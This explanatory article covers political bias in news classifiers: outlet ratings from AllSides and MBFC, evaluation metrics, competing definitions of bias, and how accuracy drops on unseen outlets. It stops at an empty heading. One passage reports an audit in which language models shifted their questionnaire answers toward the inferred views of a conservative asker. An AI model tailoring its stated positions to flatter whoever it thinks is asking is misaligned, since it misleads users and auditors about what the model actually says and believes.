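# Political bias in text classifiers: definition, measurement across media sources, and persistence

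## What does a text classifier do, and where do its political labels come from?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. News aggregators, social media platforms and researchers use classifiers to sort articles and posts by political leaning, by reliability, or by whether they contain hate speech. Political bias here refers to two different faults. The first is that a classifier may learn to recognise the outlets that supplied its training articles, so its output provides little information about the text itself. The second is that it may make more mistakes against one political side than against the other. Both faults are easier to understand after learning how a classifier works and who decided that an article was left-wing.

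### From article to category

To classify a news article about a city council's vote on rent control, the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then converts the tokens into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers representing the whole text. A final layer multiplies the vector by a set of weights to produce one raw score per category, say 1.2 for left, 0.3 for centre and −0.5 for right. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving shares of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, which add up to 1. Left has the largest share, so the output is "left". With only two categories, such as reliable and unreliable, the operator can instead set a threshold and flag a text only when its score for "unreliable" passes, for instance, 0.9.

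The program learns its weights from articles that already carry labels. In each training step, it scores some of the articles, a formula measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Many classifiers in this field start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 after training it on a large body of general text, so training on the labelled articles only has to adapt it.

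Developers divide their labelled articles into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and the test set, held back until the end, to estimate performance on new texts. In one split, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, used 26,828 news articles for training, 6,709 for validation and 1,200 for testing. They also built a media-based split, in which no outlet in the test set appears in training. Their best BERT setting used 512 tokens per article, or roughly 400 words. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, counted 1,084 words in the average article of a slightly larger version of the same dataset, so the BERT model left out more than half of a typical article.

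Three tasks recur in this research. Predicting leaning means placing a text on the left, in the centre or on the right. A news aggregator can use these predictions to offer coverage from every side, but a wrong prediction makes its selection look more balanced than it is. Judging reliability means separating trustworthy reporting from the rest. If a platform marks an accurate article as unreliable, the publisher may lose readers and income, and if it misses a fabricated story, the story spreads. In hate speech detection, a wrong flag can silence a legitimate post, such as a complaint that quotes abuse, while missing a hateful post leaves its target exposed.

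### Who rates the outlets

Two American organisations supply many of the political labels. AllSides rates the political bias of outlets and writers, but not their accuracy. It places each in one of five categories, from Left through Center to Right, and gives it a number between −6 and +6, with anything from −0.99 to +0.99 counting as Center. In an Editorial Review, six to nine reviewers from the left, centre and right look through an outlet's homepage, headlines and recent articles, and each picks a number. AllSides then takes a weighted average. In a Blind Bias Survey, ordinary Americans rate an outlet's content after AllSides has removed the branding. AllSides (2025) surveyed 543 people about five outlets, including itself. Some ratings rest on much less evidence, such as one reviewer's general impression, and AllSides gives each rating a confidence level.

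Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates both political leaning and factual reporting. It covered 9,850 active sources in July 2026, according to MBFC's *About This Data*, compared with a little over 2,400 for AllSides. Under MBFC's *Methodology*, a reviewer examines at least ten headlines and five full stories, then scores the outlet from −10 to +10 on each of four measures: economic ideology (35% of the total), social values (35%), balance in news reporting (15%) and editorials (15%). In MBFC's example, an outlet scores −2.5, −7.5, −5 and 0. The weighted sum is −0.875 − 2.625 − 0.75 + 0 = −4.25, which falls in the Left-Center band (−2.0 to −4.9). The "Least Biased" band runs from −1.9 to +1.9. A separate factual score combines failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%).

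That last 10% means that partisanship by itself counts against an outlet in its factual rating, which matters when studying political bias in reliability classifiers. MBFC's summary credibility rating gives partisanship more weight. An outlet with a High factual rating (3 points) and medium traffic (1 point) gets 3 more points if MBFC considers it Least Biased, for a total of 7 and a rating of "High Credibility." If MBFC places the same outlet on the Left or Right, it gets only 1 more point, for a total of 5 and a rating of "Medium Credibility."

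In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) built a reliability benchmark of 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They labelled publishers by MBFC category instead of using the points system, counting those in Questionable, Conspiracy-Pseudoscience and Satire as unreliable and all others as reliable. But MBFC can call a source Questionable for extreme bias, so even here "unreliable" partly means "very partisan" before any classifier is trained. MBFC also lists more low-credibility sources that lean right (1,231) than left (527), which it attributes to the sites that users submit and to large networks of right-leaning websites.

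Some researchers think that nobody should use these ratings as data. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) object that one owner makes every final decision, that MBFC never explains its weights, and that it redesigned its scoring in 2025, so ratings from before and after may not be comparable. (Verhoeven and colleagues collected their labels in October 2024, before the redesign.) Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues found MBFC in 372 papers and could not identify one that adequately described it as the opinions of a single person. MBFC, which now quotes that count on its methodology page, answers that there is no accepted scientific formula for measuring political bias and that its ratings are structured human assessments. Unexplained weights can still be reasonable, and researchers can check this by comparing MBFC's ratings with other people's.

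### Do the raters agree?

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of the quality of news domains and found that the ratings generally correlated highly.

The evidence on political leaning is thinner. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) compared hand-coded scores for a handful of outlets with those of two raters and found a correlation of 0.92 with MBFC (seven outlets) and 0.95 with Ad Fontes Media, another American rater (eight outlets), where 1 would be perfect. With so few outlets, scores can correlate strongly just because everyone agrees about the most extreme ones. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) used opening paragraphs from coverage of 9,982 news events and found that ChatGPT's scores for the text leaned, on average, the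 same way as AllSides' rating of the outlet. In *DomainDemo* (2025), Yang, Goel and colleagues matched over 1.5 million Twitter users to American voter records and scored each website, regardless of its content, by comparing the share of Republicans who posted links to it with the share of Democrats who did. They also report substantial agreement with existing classifications.

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues give little weight to this kind of agreement because raters who absorbed the same political common sense will agree whether or not it is right. The objection is fair, but agreement still matters for building a classifier, since it means different raters would probably give most of the clearly partisan outlets the same labels. The labels are less certain nearer the middle. AllSides itself notes that many modern outlets fall on the border between Center and Lean Left, where a hundredth of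 a point can decide which label thousands of articles receive.

### From the outlet to its articles

Verhoeven and colleagues describe three levels at which people attach reliability labels: the claim, the article and the publisher. Finer labels are more precise but much more expensive, and few research teams can pay experts to read everything. Most large datasets therefore use distant supervision, which gives every article the label of its outlet, so one rating can determine the labels of thousands of articles. Of the seven news datasets with AllSides labels that Volf and Simko gathered, five use this method.

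Giving each article its outlet's label can mislabel some articles. Baly and colleagues downloaded 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, along with the label AllSides had given each article. That label differed from the outlet's in 1,080 cases, or 3.11%. Volf and Simko call this acceptable, which seems reasonable if the figure is right.

It may well be too low. Baly and colleagues say the article labels come from surveys and reviews, but AllSides describes these as procedures for rating outlets, and says its ratings belong to outlets and writers. Many of the "article-level" labels could therefore be the outlet's rating, with some of the exceptions coming from columnists who have their own rating. A 2019 competition on detecting hyperpartisan news gives another reason for caution. The organisers supplied 754,000 articles with distant labels and 1,273 labelled by hand, and Baly and colleagues report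 that all the top systems did best when they ignored the distantly labelled articles.

An outlet's rating can also change. AllSides (2026) asked six reviewers to assess 15 headlines and 7 articles from The Bulwark, an American political site, and then moved its rating from Lean Right to Left, at −3.57. The reviewers noted that the bias varied from article to article. Under distant supervision with three categories, every Bulwark article in a dataset would change from right to left when the labels were next updated, even though the text was the same.

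Even if outlet ratings were perfectly accurate, a program could score well just by recognising the outlet. If 97% of the labels match the outlet's rating, a program that did nothing else could score 97%.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a classifier has processed 100 test articles. A confusion matrix sets the true labels against the predictions:

| True label | Predicted left | Predicted centre | Predicted right |
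|---|---|---|---|
| Left (40) | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Centre (20) | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Right (40) | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, (30 + 12 + 25) / 100, or 67%. Precision is the share of predictions for a category that are correct. The classifier called 30 articles "right" and 25 of them were, so its precision for that category is 0.83. Recall is the share of a category's true cases that the classifier found, which for the right is 25 out of 40, or 0.63. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is 0.71 for the right, 0.75 for the left and 0.48 for the centre.

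Macro F1 is the plain average of those three, 0.65. Each category counts equally regardless of size, so the score is harder to inflate than accuracy. In Baly and colleagues' test set, a rule that gives every article the most common label reaches an accuracy of 41.67% but a macro F1 of only 19.61 out of 100.

Mean absolute error (MAE) counts larger mistakes more heavily. With the categories numbered 0, 1 and 2, it is the average distance between each article's predicted and true category. Here 26 articles are one step off and 7 are two steps off, so the MAE is (26 + 14) / 100 = 0.40. If the classifier had put those 7 in the centre, the MAE would drop to 0.33, but accuracy would still be 67%. The direction of a mistake doesn't matter, so labelling a left article as right adds as much to the MAE as labelling a right article as left.

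For reliability and hate speech there are two categories, and the two kinds of mistake have names. Suppose 20 articles in 100 are truly unreliable, a base rate of 20%:

| True label | Flagged as unreliable | Passed as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable (20) | 8 | 12 |
| Reliable (80) | 2 | 78 |

The 2 reliable articles that the classifier flagged are false positives, so the false positive rate is 2 out of 80, or 2.5%. The 12 unreliable articles it missed are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Accuracy is still 86%, even though the classifier missed most of the unreliable articles.

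The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells. It is the product of the two correct counts minus the product of the two wrong ones, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals: (8 × 78 − 2 × 12) / √(10 × 90 × 20 × 80) = 600 / 1,200 = 0.50. Perfect classification gives 1 and guessing gives 0. Verhoeven and colleagues prefer the MCC to F1 for comparing experiments because F1 depends heavily on the category sizes. Tossing a coin for each article would give an F1 of about 0.29 for the unreliable category here and 0.50 in a collection where half the articles are unreliable, but an MCC of 0 in both.

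### One line from left to right

MAE treats left, centre and right as evenly spaced points on a line. Volf and Simko acknowledge that this is a considerable simplification, because each side runs from moderate to extreme, economic and social views can fall on different sides, and a single text may support the left on one topic and the right on another. Opposing views can also cancel out in MBFC's scoring. An outlet that favours an extensive welfare state (−5 on economics) and conservative social values (+5), with balanced news and editorials, scores exactly 0, or "Least Biased". The centre category is ambiguous too. Baly and colleagues define a centre article as one with a centrist ideology, which differs from an article with no political content.

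The division between left and right also depends on the country. MBFC tailors its scale primarily to the United States and warns that "liberal" may mean something else abroad; in Australia, as Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues point out, the Liberal Party is the conservative one. AllSides aims to reflect the average judgement of Americans. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), which used AllSides ratings, noted that those for the BBC and the Guardian reflect how Americans perceive them. Baly and colleagues acknowledge that the division does not align perfectly even among Western countries. Sources outside the English-speaking world may have no label at all. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) examined news results in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States, found no MBFC rating for most of the Brazilian sources, and dropped them from its analysis of political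 bias.

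## What does it mean for a classifier to be politically biased?

A biased article and a biased classifier are different things. After a man attacked Paul Pelosi, the husband of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, CNN quoted her telling Republicans to stop the disinformation, CNBC set out the criminal charges, and Fox News described the suspect as an illegal immigrant. *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (Kamal, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) uses the three stories to illustrate left, centre and right coverage. A classifier that labels them left, centre and right is correct, however slanted the stories are. It would be flawed if it labelled the CNBC story "right", or if it got all three correct only by recognising each outlet's house style.

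Researchers use "bias" to describe outlets, articles and classifiers, sometimes in the same paper. Classifier bias itself has several definitions, and a classifier can be biased under one but not another.

### Unfair treatment

The philosopher Peters (2022) gives the broadest definition in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under this definition, algorithmic political bias occurs when a system's output tends to violate a moral or social standard, so that it unfairly privileges or discriminates against people, groups or content because of their political orientation. AI researchers have not agreed on what "fair" means, so Peters uses a rough dictionary sense, "impartial and just treatment".

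Peters describes two kinds of case. In one, a program makes more mistakes about one political group. For example, Marxists are rare among American professors, so a program that sorts people into academics and non-academics, and picks up political cues from their CVs, will have been trained on few Marxist academics and may wrongly classify more of them as non-academics. In the other, a program uses political orientation where it should be irrelevant. A hiring program might mark down a conservative's application to run an AI company in Silicon Valley, where few conservatives work, because past appointees were rarely conservative.

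In the second kind of case, a classifier can be accurate and still be biased. Peters imagines a scholarship program trained on correct and representative records from a place where liberal students achieve less. If it prefers conservatives among applicants with identical grades, Peters still counts it as biased. By the same reasoning, a reliability classifier that marked an article down for leaning right would be biased even if most unreliable outlets in the training data leaned right and marking such articles down raised its accuracy. The argument doesn't apply to a classifier whose task is to predict leaning.

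Peters sets aside personalised feeds, which show people more of what they have already viewed, and filters that enforce an operator's policy, such as blocking Nazi content. Some of these may be biased too, but Peters thinks the cases are debatable or hard to isolate. The bigger gap is that the definition doesn't include a way to measure bias. Two people with different ideas of fairness can look at the same error rates and disagree about whether the classifier is biased.

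*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) separates statistical bias, a technical term with no moral content, from bias "of moral import", a distinction that goes back to Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996). In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson also once supervised an exam in a hall where nearly all the students had surnames beginning with Z and were Asian, but the sorting did no harm because they had the same desks and lighting as everyone else. Skewed errors in a classifier may likewise matter little to a historian making a rough count of old articles but a great deal to a publisher whose articles a platform hides.

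### Failure on new outlets

Kamal and colleagues use the same term, "algorithmic political bias", for a different problem. They call classifiers biased toward the outlets in their training data because the classifiers fail to predict the leaning of articles from other outlets. In their own test, accuracy fell from 75% to 52%. This problem is source dependence, meaning that the classifier relies on signs of which outlet wrote the text, and those signs don't help when the outlet is new.

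Kamal and colleagues call such predictions discriminatory, but source dependence does not inherently favor the left or the right. A classifier that performed equally badly on new left-wing and right-wing outlets would still count as politically biased under their definition.

A fall in performance is also imperfect evidence of what the classifier relies on, because new outlets may cover different subjects as well as write in a different style. Verhoeven and colleagues tested their reliability classifier on unseen outlets and, separately, on unseen topics, and found a small but consistent overlap between the two sets of test articles.

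A good result on new outlets can also mislead. Kamal and colleagues propose a model that takes as input both the article and its publisher's Wikipedia page. This can help with outlets missing from the training data, so by their test the bias has shrunk. But the model still relies on information about the source, and it could give two very different articles the same label because they came from the same website.

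### Equal rates for left and right

Research on fairness in machine learning offers three criteria that require no judgement about motives or morals. For a classifier that flags unreliable articles, let *L* be the outlet's leaning, *Y* be 1 if the article is truly unreliable and 0 if it is reliable, *Ŷ* be 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 otherwise, and *S* be the classifier's score between 0 and 1. P(A | B) means the probability of A among articles for which B is true.

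Independence requires the classifier to flag the same share of articles on each side:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *L* = left) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *L* = right)

Under one definition, a classifier that flags unreliable articles is politically unbiased if it flags the same share of left-leaning and right-leaning articles. This criterion ignores whether the flags are correct. Suppose 10% of left-leaning articles and 20% of right-leaning articles are unreliable. A classifier that flagged exactly those articles would fail the criterion. A classifier that flagged 15% of each group would pass, even if it selected the left-leaning articles carefully and the right-leaning ones at random.

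Separation requires equal error rates once the true label is fixed:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *L* = left) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *L* = right)

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *L* = left) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *L* = right)

The first line compares false positive rates. The second compares the shares of unreliable articles that the classifier catches, so equal shares mean equal false negative rates. The perfect classifier passes this time. The weak point is *Y*, because if the raters were harsher on one side when labeling outlets unreliable, a classifier can match their labels equally well on both sides and repeat the harshness.

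Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing on each side:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *L* = left) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *L* = right) = *s*

Calibration requires that 80% of the articles scoring 0.8 be unreliable, among left-leaning and right-leaning articles alike. This makes the scores useful to anyone who reads them, but a calibrated classifier can still miss every unreliable article from one side. Suppose 10% of left-leaning articles are unreliable and the classifier gives every left-leaning article a score of 0.1. Those scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose it also gives right-leaning articles well-calibrated scores ranging from 0.01 to 0.95. If the operator flags everything above 0.9, all the flagged articles will be right-leaning, and no unreliable left-leaning article will be caught.

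An imperfect classifier generally cannot meet all three criteria when the two sides have different base rates, so anyone who uses the criteria has to choose among them.

None of the three criteria works well for a classifier that predicts political leaning, because an article's group is also the correct answer. Independence would require the classifier to label left and right articles "left" equally often, which would make it useless. Separation would require comparing left and right articles that have the same true leaning, and no such articles exist.

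### Errors with a direction

For leaning, the natural question is whether the mistakes move articles left more than right. In the 100-article table in the previous section, the classifier moved 20 articles left (5 from centre to left, 10 from right to centre and 5 from right to left) and 13 right. Mean absolute error doesn't show this imbalance because it ignores the direction of each mistake. The rightward mistakes add up to 15 steps and the leftward ones to 25. Counting rightward steps as positive, the average signed error is (15 − 25) / 100 = −0.10, or a tenth of a step to the left.

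The signed average depends on the mix of articles, though. A program that labels every article "centre" scores 0 on a test set with equal numbers of left and right articles. On a set with 60 right, 20 left and 20 centre articles it scores −0.40, although it still moves left and right articles equally far. Calculating the average shift separately for each true leaning is safer. In the earlier table, left articles moved 0.30 steps to the right on average and right articles moved 0.50 steps to the left, so the leftward tilt is not just a result of the article mix.

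Classifiers often label left and right articles as centre. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to label 12,000 news articles divided equally among left, centre and right. All the commercial models chose "centre" too often. This is a directional bias only if the models mislabel one side's articles as centre more often than the other's.

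Even the terms for a bias's direction can be ambiguous. Kennedy and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 rated articles as further right than their labels, and they call this a "left-wing bias", presumably because someone on the left sees everyone else as further right. Others would call it a right-wing bias. Reporting both the true label and the predicted label avoids this ambiguity.

A push to the left does not necessarily favour the left either. Suppose a news aggregator uses the classifier from the earlier table and shows readers 120 articles labelled "left" and 120 labelled "right". At the table's rates, the first group would contain 90 left, 15 centre and 15 right articles, and the second 8 left, 12 centre and 100 right. Readers would see 98 left-wing articles and 115 right-wing ones, partly because 15 of the places meant for left-wing articles would be filled by right-wing ones.

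### One fault without the other

Two hypothetical reliability classifiers show that source dependence and directional bias can occur separately. Each classifier judges 100 reliable and 100 unreliable articles from each of four groups of outlets. Outlets are "seen" if they also supplied training articles and "unseen" otherwise.

| Outlets | A: reliable articles flagged | A: unreliable articles missed | B: reliable articles flagged | B: unreliable articles missed |
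|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, seen | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Right, seen | 5 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Left, unseen | 30 | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Right, unseen | 30 | 40 | 25 | 20 |

Classifier A is 92.5% accurate on outlets it has seen and 65% accurate on unseen outlets, and the drop is the same for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. It has source dependence but no directional bias. Classifier B is 82.5% accurate on seen and unseen outlets alike, but it flags a reliable right-leaning article five times as often as a reliable left-leaning one. It has directional bias, and nothing in its results suggests source dependence.

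Each test detects only one of the faults. A developer who used a random split would see only the upper two rows and prefer A. A media-based split would expose A's weakness, but B would look perfectly stable. B's fault would show only in error rates broken down by political leaning.

A classifier that performs worse on unseen outlets can also have different error rates for left- and right-leaning articles. Suppose a platform adopts classifier A, and 20% of the platform's reliable left-leaning articles come from unseen outlets, compared with 60% of its reliable right-leaning ones. The false positive rate would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% on the left and 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20% on the right. Right-leaning publishers would have good reason to complain, even though A's error rates are the same for left and right among seen outlets and among unseen ones. To tell whether such a gap comes from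 political leaning or from unseen outlets, a tester needs error rates by leaning for seen and unseen outlets separately.

### Answers to political questionnaires

Many reports of political bias in AI are based on how a large language model scores on a political questionnaire, rather than on either kind of test. A popular choice is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must agree or disagree with each one, mildly or strongly, and the test places them on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

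*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that all six models it tested leaned left on this test. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between −1.10 and −1.18. Kennedy and colleagues asked nine models, including these two, to label news articles, and the main error of these two was choosing "centre" too often. Nobody could have predicted that from the questionnaire, because it records which statements a model endorses, whereas directional bias concerns mistakes about texts that other people wrote. The questionnaire also involves no outlets, so it cannot detect source dependence, and a BERT classifier that can only output "left", "centre" or "right" cannot take it.

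The scores also change with the wording of the question and the identity of the person asking. When Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of each proposition instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, the model's score moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That is further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. In the 2026 audit, models shifted their answers to the right for a conservative Republican, and these shifts were eight times as large as shifts to the left.

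*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on the ground that earlier work found models leaning the same way on many different questionnaires. That is a reasonable defence of the direction the test reports. Even when Röttger and colleagues changed the wording, both models they tested stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. The exact scores deserve less trust, and a score near zero does not show that a model is unbiased. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out that random answers average out to the centre under their design, which rotates the order and format of the options.

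Debevc and colleagues also tested whether political positions carry over to classification by having models detect hate speech while adopting different political personas. The persona had only a modest effect compared with the size of the model and the group under attack. The researchers concluded that a model's place on the political compass does not map simply onto its bias in practical tasks.

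It is better to test the classification itself. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) did this by inserting the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and asking seven models whether each sentence was positive or negative about the person named. Since the rest of the sentence stayed the same, differences in the models' answers had to come from the name. The models favoured left-wing politicians and were biased against far-right ones. This is direct evidence of directional bias in judging sentiment towards politicians, but not in judging the leaning or reliability of articles.

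### Which definition to use

For a news aggregator that keeps adding websites, source dependence is the first thing to check, followed by the direction of the errors on new outlets. If the aggregator only carries outlets from the classifier's training data, source dependence may not reduce accuracy, but a list of outlet ratings would then work about as well as the classifier. A researcher who estimates how much of a country's news leans left should worry most about directional error, because errors in the same direction add up in a total instead of partly canceling out.

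Independence is a poor standard of fairness for a platform that flags articles, but it is easy to monitor. Monitoring it requires only the flags and the outlets' leanings, while separation and calibration also require someone to establish which articles were truly unreliable. If the share of right-leaning articles that get flagged doubled overnight, the platform would know to investigate. Calibration matters most when human reviewers use the scores to decide what to read first.

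Separation suits decisions to hide or label articles because it shows which groups the errors affect. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) distinguishes between a claim's sources, who publish it, its subjects, whom it describes, and its seekers, who read it. Flagging a true claim mainly hurts the source, while missing a false one hurts the reader and sometimes the subject's reputation. The relevant political leaning may therefore be that of the publisher, the reader or the politician in the story, and a platform that compares error rates only by publisher can miss disparities that affect the other two.

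Measuring a classifier's bias does not settle Peters's question about fairness, as an example from Neumann and colleagues shows. When conservatives complained that misinformation labels were biased against them, Facebook reportedly relaxed some of its standards and left up, unlabeled, content it would previously have flagged. This helped conservative publishers but left conservative readers more exposed to false stories.

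## What happens when a classifier is tested on outlets it has never seen?

A political text classifier usually does much worse on outlets that supplied none of its training articles. In published tests, the drop ranges from almost nothing to performance no better than guessing. Its size depends heavily on how many outlets the classifier trained on and which ones it was tested on.

A classifier is also most useful on unrated outlets, because anyone who wants to block known unreliable websites can keep a list of them, as Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*.

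### One test set, two training sets

Baly and colleagues used the same test set for the random split and the media-based split. If each split had its own test articles, a drop in accuracy could just mean that the articles from unseen outlets were harder. The test set had 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. The two conditions differ mainly in how the researchers used the other 5,470 articles in the collection from those outlets.

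For the media-based split, the researchers left out the 5,470 other articles from the test outlets. They trained on 22,969 articles from 46 outlets and validated on 5,098 articles from 15 others, so they also chose the classifier's settings using outlets absent from training. For the random split, they combined the 5,470 articles with those from the other 61 outlets, then used four-fifths of the total for training and the rest for validation. The classifier therefore trained on an average of about 365 other articles from each test outlet. In both conditions, the researchers first deleted the names of authors and outlets from the texts.

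They tried two kinds of model, BERT and an LSTM, an older and much smaller design that processes a text word by word:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 (out of 100) | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest label | 41.67% | 19.61 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, random split | 66.17% | 65.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, media-based split | 32.30% | 31.51 | 0.97 |
| BERT, random split | 79.83% | 80.19 | 0.33 |
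| BERT, media-based split | 36.75% | 35.53 | 0.90 |

BERT's accuracy fell by 43 points when it was trained without articles from the test outlets, leaving it less accurate than a rule that gives every article the same label. The rule has a slight advantage, because it works only if someone knows which label is most common in the test set. BERT did barely better than picking labels at random, which needs no such knowledge and would give an accuracy of 33% and a macro F1 of about 33.

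Baly and colleagues acknowledge that Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues had already found in 2019 that propaganda detectors can make far more errors on unseen sources, and that more powerful models are affected more. The table fits that pattern, since BERT's performance fell more than the LSTM's.

The 2020 figures are the founding result for classifiers of political leaning, but they aren't an estimate of how well current classifiers do. BERT dates from 2018, the researchers trained each model only once, and the same paper describes training methods that raise the score on unseen outlets.

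### Drawing the outlets at random

Kamal and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023. They describe the 12 test outlets used in 2020 as hand-picked, and instead tested on a random 7% of outlets. Accuracy fell from 74.9% to 51.6%, as mentioned earlier. BERT's macro F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and its MAE rose from 0.38 to 0.59. They made four media-based splits with different outlets and found weaker performance on unseen outlets in all of them, although the 51.6% comes from just one split.

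The loss was 23 points this time, about half as large as before. Kamal and colleagues credit the better score on unseen outlets to minor tuning of BERT's settings. The tuning may explain part of the improvement, but they also tested on different outlets, and the published numbers aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

The datasets don't match either. Kamal and colleagues say they used the 2020 dataset, but they count 37,554 articles from 389 outlets, whereas the 2020 paper reports 34,737 articles from 73. Volf and Simko also found about 37,550 articles in their copy, so the public release is probably larger than the version in the original paper. If the 2,817 extra articles came from the 316 extra outlets, those outlets would average about nine articles each. Drawing 7% of 389 outlets gives about 27 outlets instead of 12, but if most of the 27 have very few articles, a few large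 outlets could still determine the result.

In the same paper, RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, scored only 36.1% on unseen outlets, with a macro F1 of 0.176. A program that gave every article the same label, and was right 36.1% of the time, would have almost exactly that macro F1. It is therefore more likely that training failed and the model never learned to tell the categories apart than that it was extremely source-dependent. Volf and Simko had this problem with their own models, which sometimes learned to predict a single category until the researchers adjusted how quickly the weights could change at the start of training. A low score on unseen outlets is evidence of source dependence only if the same model, trained in the same way, does well on familiar ones.

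### Meaningless labels

Classifiers that judge reliability also lose accuracy on outlets they have never seen. Zhou and colleagues used a 2018 collection of news articles with one reliability label per website, and balanced it so that guessing would be 50% accurate. RoBERTa, given the title and article, was 96.94% accurate on a random split. When they assigned whole websites to either training or evaluation, its accuracy averaged 80.36% over five such splits.

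They then checked the random split by shuffling the labels among the websites. A respected newspaper might now count as unreliable and a hoax site as reliable, but all of a site's articles still shared one label. Because the labels no longer depended on reliability, a classifier could score well only by working out which site an article came from.

| Classifier and input | Random split, true labels | Random split, shuffled labels | Unseen websites, true labels |
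|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title only | 77.45% | 66.29% | 67.18% |
| RoBERTa, title only | 85.22% | 74.37% | 70.40% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.94% | 95.04% | 80.36% |

RoBERTa still scored 95.04% when the labels were meaningless. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models memorise the sites instead of doing the real task. It is hard to dispute that memorisation could explain most of the score on the random split, but it doesn't account for everything the model learned. The model scored 80% on new sites, where a classifier that had only memorised sites would score 50%.

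Some of that 80% may come from unseen sites that closely resemble training sites with the same label. For each unseen site, the researchers measured the distance between its articles and those of the nearest training site with the opposite label, then divided this by the distance to the nearest training site with the same label. A higher ratio means that the new site is relatively closer to a known site of its own kind. The ten sites that RoBERTa classified best had ratios roughly twice as high as the ten it classified worst, under four different distance measures. A new hoax site that copies an old one is therefore easy to catch, but the researchers expect newly created unreliable sites to differ from old ones, which would put performance in practice towards the lower end of their results.

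Taking a majority vote over all of a site's articles raised average accuracy to 85.14% of sites, but always guessing the more common kind of site would have been right for 69.29%. The vote was least reliable for sites with fewer than 100 articles, and a new site may well have that few.

### More outlets, smaller losses

The losses are smaller in *misinfo-general*, a reliability benchmark that Verhoeven and colleagues built from 488 publishers. For each year from 2017 to 2022, they held out the publishers with the fewest articles until these made up about 20% of the total. The average MCC was 0.48 on familiar publishers and 0.37 on new ones.

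Verhoeven and colleagues had expected a bigger loss. They suggest that their training data might be varied enough for the model to learn something that carries over between publishers. To test this, they reduced the variety by training on only the one, two or three most prolific publishers in each MBFC category, and left the test set unchanged. Each training set still held hundreds of thousands of articles. With one publisher per category, the average loss grew from 0.1 to 0.5, and it shrank as they added the second and third.

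This is the best evidence that the number of outlets matters more than the number of articles. Part of the wider gap could come from higher scores on familiar outlets, because a handful of publishers is easy to tell apart. But those higher scores would reflect the same fault, which is that the classifier recognizes publishers instead of political bias. A developer who trains on a few big outlets will get an excellent test score but a classifier that is of little use on other outlets.

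In *Balancing Transparency and Accuracy*, Nunez Martinez, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, on articles from eight outlets. The left category contained only the Palmer Report and Bipartisan News. The network reached F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.98 on held-back articles from the same eight outlets. It was then tested on about 1,500 articles each from CNN and Fox News, which were not in the training data. It labelled most Fox articles centre but gave CNN no consistent leaning. In the first quarter of 2022, it labelled 54% of CNN's articles right and 20% left. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the articles had no individual labels to check against, and some of CNN's output is surely centrist, but nobody who rates outlets would place CNN on the right. Outlet names such as "Palmer" and "AP" were among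 the words that most influenced the network's predictions, and they don't help it classify CNN articles.

### Whole datasets and newer classifiers

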